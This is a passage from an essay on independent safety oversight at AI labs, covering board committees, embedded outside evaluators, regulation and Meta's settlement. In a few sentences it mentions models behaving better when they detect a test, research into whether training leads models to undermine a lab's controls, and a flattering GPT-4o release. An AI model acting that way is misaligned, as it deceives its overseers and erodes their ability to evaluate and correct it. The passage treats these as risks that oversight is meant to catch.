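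The new system faced a public test in 2006. Before the shuttle Discovery launched that July, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because they worried that more foam would come off the tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, reasoning that a crew in a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely.

The two officials therefore had no veto. But they kept their jobs, their objection was on the record, and everyone knew who had overruled it. The Columbia engineers' requests for photographs had stopped at middle managers.

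The shuttle's later safety record cannot show how much the reform helped. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and lost none in the remaining 22. Even if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 per cent. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting each shuttle's heat shield in orbit, and these changes may also have reduced the risk.

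A rocket launch suits this kind of control because it has one moment when everyone can wait for an answer. AI development has many such moments, and some of the worst incidents so far happened during testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an independent supervisor halt a training run above a stated amount of computing, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it.

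Another proposal would have labs publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If a lab finishes a model every four months and reviewers need six months for each, the lab builds three models a year and the reviewers check two, so the number of unchecked models grows by one every year. Before training begins, the lab would also state which checks it must finish before the next step, so it could not change the rule when a release date was near.

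### OpenAI's board committee

A board can overrule the chief executive, which no employee can do. Under OpenAI's published policy, the board's Safety and Security Committee has access to the company's safety processes and can review decisions and demand reports. The policy also allows the full board to reverse a decision or order a different course of action. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release.

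It is less clear whether the committee has ever used this power. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has since paused training and cancelled a model over safety problems, but press reports do not show that the committee ordered either step.

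An unused power can still influence people, since managers may fix a problem to avoid a confrontation. But managers may also learn that nobody will ever use it. The Swiss banking regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Board members also work part-time and depend on the company for information, so they may never hear about a dispute that one executive has already settled. OpenAI could let the head of safety meet the committee without other executives present. It could also publish how many decisions the committee had reviewed and how many had changed as a result, without revealing secrets about a model. The number of decisions the committee changed is more informative than how many it stopped, because a good committee may rarely need to stop anything.

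### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own employees have. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

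For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning with the evaluators. They also shared information about how staff used and monitored the models, and they approved which confidential details METR could publish.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose from a critical report than a non-profit does.

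OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine OpenAI's controls and whether anyone would notice if it did.

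The rules on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the system's logs to publish this. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it lets the company delay or block a true report that has no other evidence.

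Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. That is more than companies had offered in the 12 policies Stelling and colleagues assessed, none of which promised to let evaluators write their reports without interference.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators who have only access are auditors, not supervisors like those in banking, which Amodei had cited as his model. A bank supervisor's pay does not depend on the bank's goodwill. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or revoke the bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating labs pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. A named person whom the lab could not dismiss would have the power to stop it.

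Their criticism is strongest on the power to act, since none of the published terms lets an evaluator halt anything. It is weaker on money, because METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so at least one evaluator does not have to depend on fees from a single lab. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four partners, is less clearly independent. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it cares about more than pleasing OpenAI.

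Publishing a safety team's findings can put some pressure on a company even if the team has no veto, because customers, investors and legislators can read a critical report. But *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions.

Even if a contract gave evaluators a veto, a lab that stood to lose years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the project to a country where it did not apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and say that lasting supervision will need a law. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

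### What the law requires inside a company

Current law mostly requires AI companies to describe their internal governance but lets them design it. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that covers internal governance, but it does not require a risk executive, an internal auditor or a board committee. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares in November.

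The European Union comes closer to the banks' model. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice, which lists arrangements that would satisfy the code's rule on internal responsibilities. They include a board committee or other independent body to oversee the largest risks, a way to check that the controls work, and a senior executive who monitors those risks but does not run research or product development. A vice-president in charge of both research and safety could not be that executive, but a company may appoint someone else or meet the rule another way. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

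Some proposals would move part of the decision outside the company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei went further and called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Such an agency could also strengthen the company's own safety staff. Product managers already listen when a lawyer tells them something is illegal, and they would have a similar reason to listen to a colleague who said a model would fail its government test.

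### Whether Meta's settlement changes the calculation

Liability instead makes harm expensive after it has happened. In August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), the company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agree to comparable protections.

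The full amount, paid in equal instalments, would be about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. By comparison, Meta's staff once estimated that hiding like counts from everyone would cost the company 1 per cent of its advertising revenue, which would be about $2 billion a year at 2025 sales.

A company that cared only about money would also consider how likely it was to be caught. Suppose that delaying a safety measure for six years earns it $1 billion a year, and that the eventual penalty is $17 billion. Delay pays if the company thinks the chance of the penalty is below 6/17, or about 35 per cent. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) compares Big Tech privacy settlements of the past four years, the second-largest of which was $1.4 billion. With a penalty of that size, delay would pay even if the company were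 certain to be caught. Meta's settlement therefore changes the calculation, but only for companies that think they are fairly likely to face a similar one. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (EPIC, 2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so Meta's total cost could still rise.

Money paid over ten years may have little effect on the managers who made the decisions, many of whom will have left. The required product changes are harder to avoid. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says Meta must stop showing like counts to users under 18 and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. Meta would need the court's permission to drop these measures, so they no longer have to be justified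 by their effect on growth.

Some of the terms also deal with competition. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the default daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and the night-time block gets longer. A company that fears losing teenagers to a rival has less reason to resist a limit that the rival must also apply, and an internal safety team could never have arranged for other companies to accept the same limit.

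The settlement, which required a court's approval, also provides for an independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information. The auditor cannot halt a product, but can report concerns directly to the attorneys general, who can take Meta back to court. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent.

### What independence costs

Each additional veto will block some harmless products. If five reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe launches, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 23 per cent of them. Executives would soon look for ways around such a system. One reviewer for each clearly defined risk, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would do less damage.

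Reviews can also slow repairs. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release. A company that required a full safety review for every change might have left the faulty model running while it reviewed the replacement. It makes sense to let staff switch off a feature or restore an earlier version first and have reviewers examine the decision afterwards.

Independent reviewers may check paperwork instead of safety because paperwork is easier to check. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff had written every required report but never ask whether the model was dangerous. Bromley and Powell described this gap between practice and purpose.

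Distance from the product can also leave a safety team badly informed, as happened to some ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. Outside evaluators add a security risk, since a thief might reach a lab's secrets through any of them. One evaluator, METR, has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

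A team with a veto can use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Facebook's policy team, which worked outside the product groups, blocked a medical misinformation model because the model affected conservatives more than liberals. A company can limit this misuse by listing the risks that justify a veto and requiring the team to give written reasons, which the board can check against the list.
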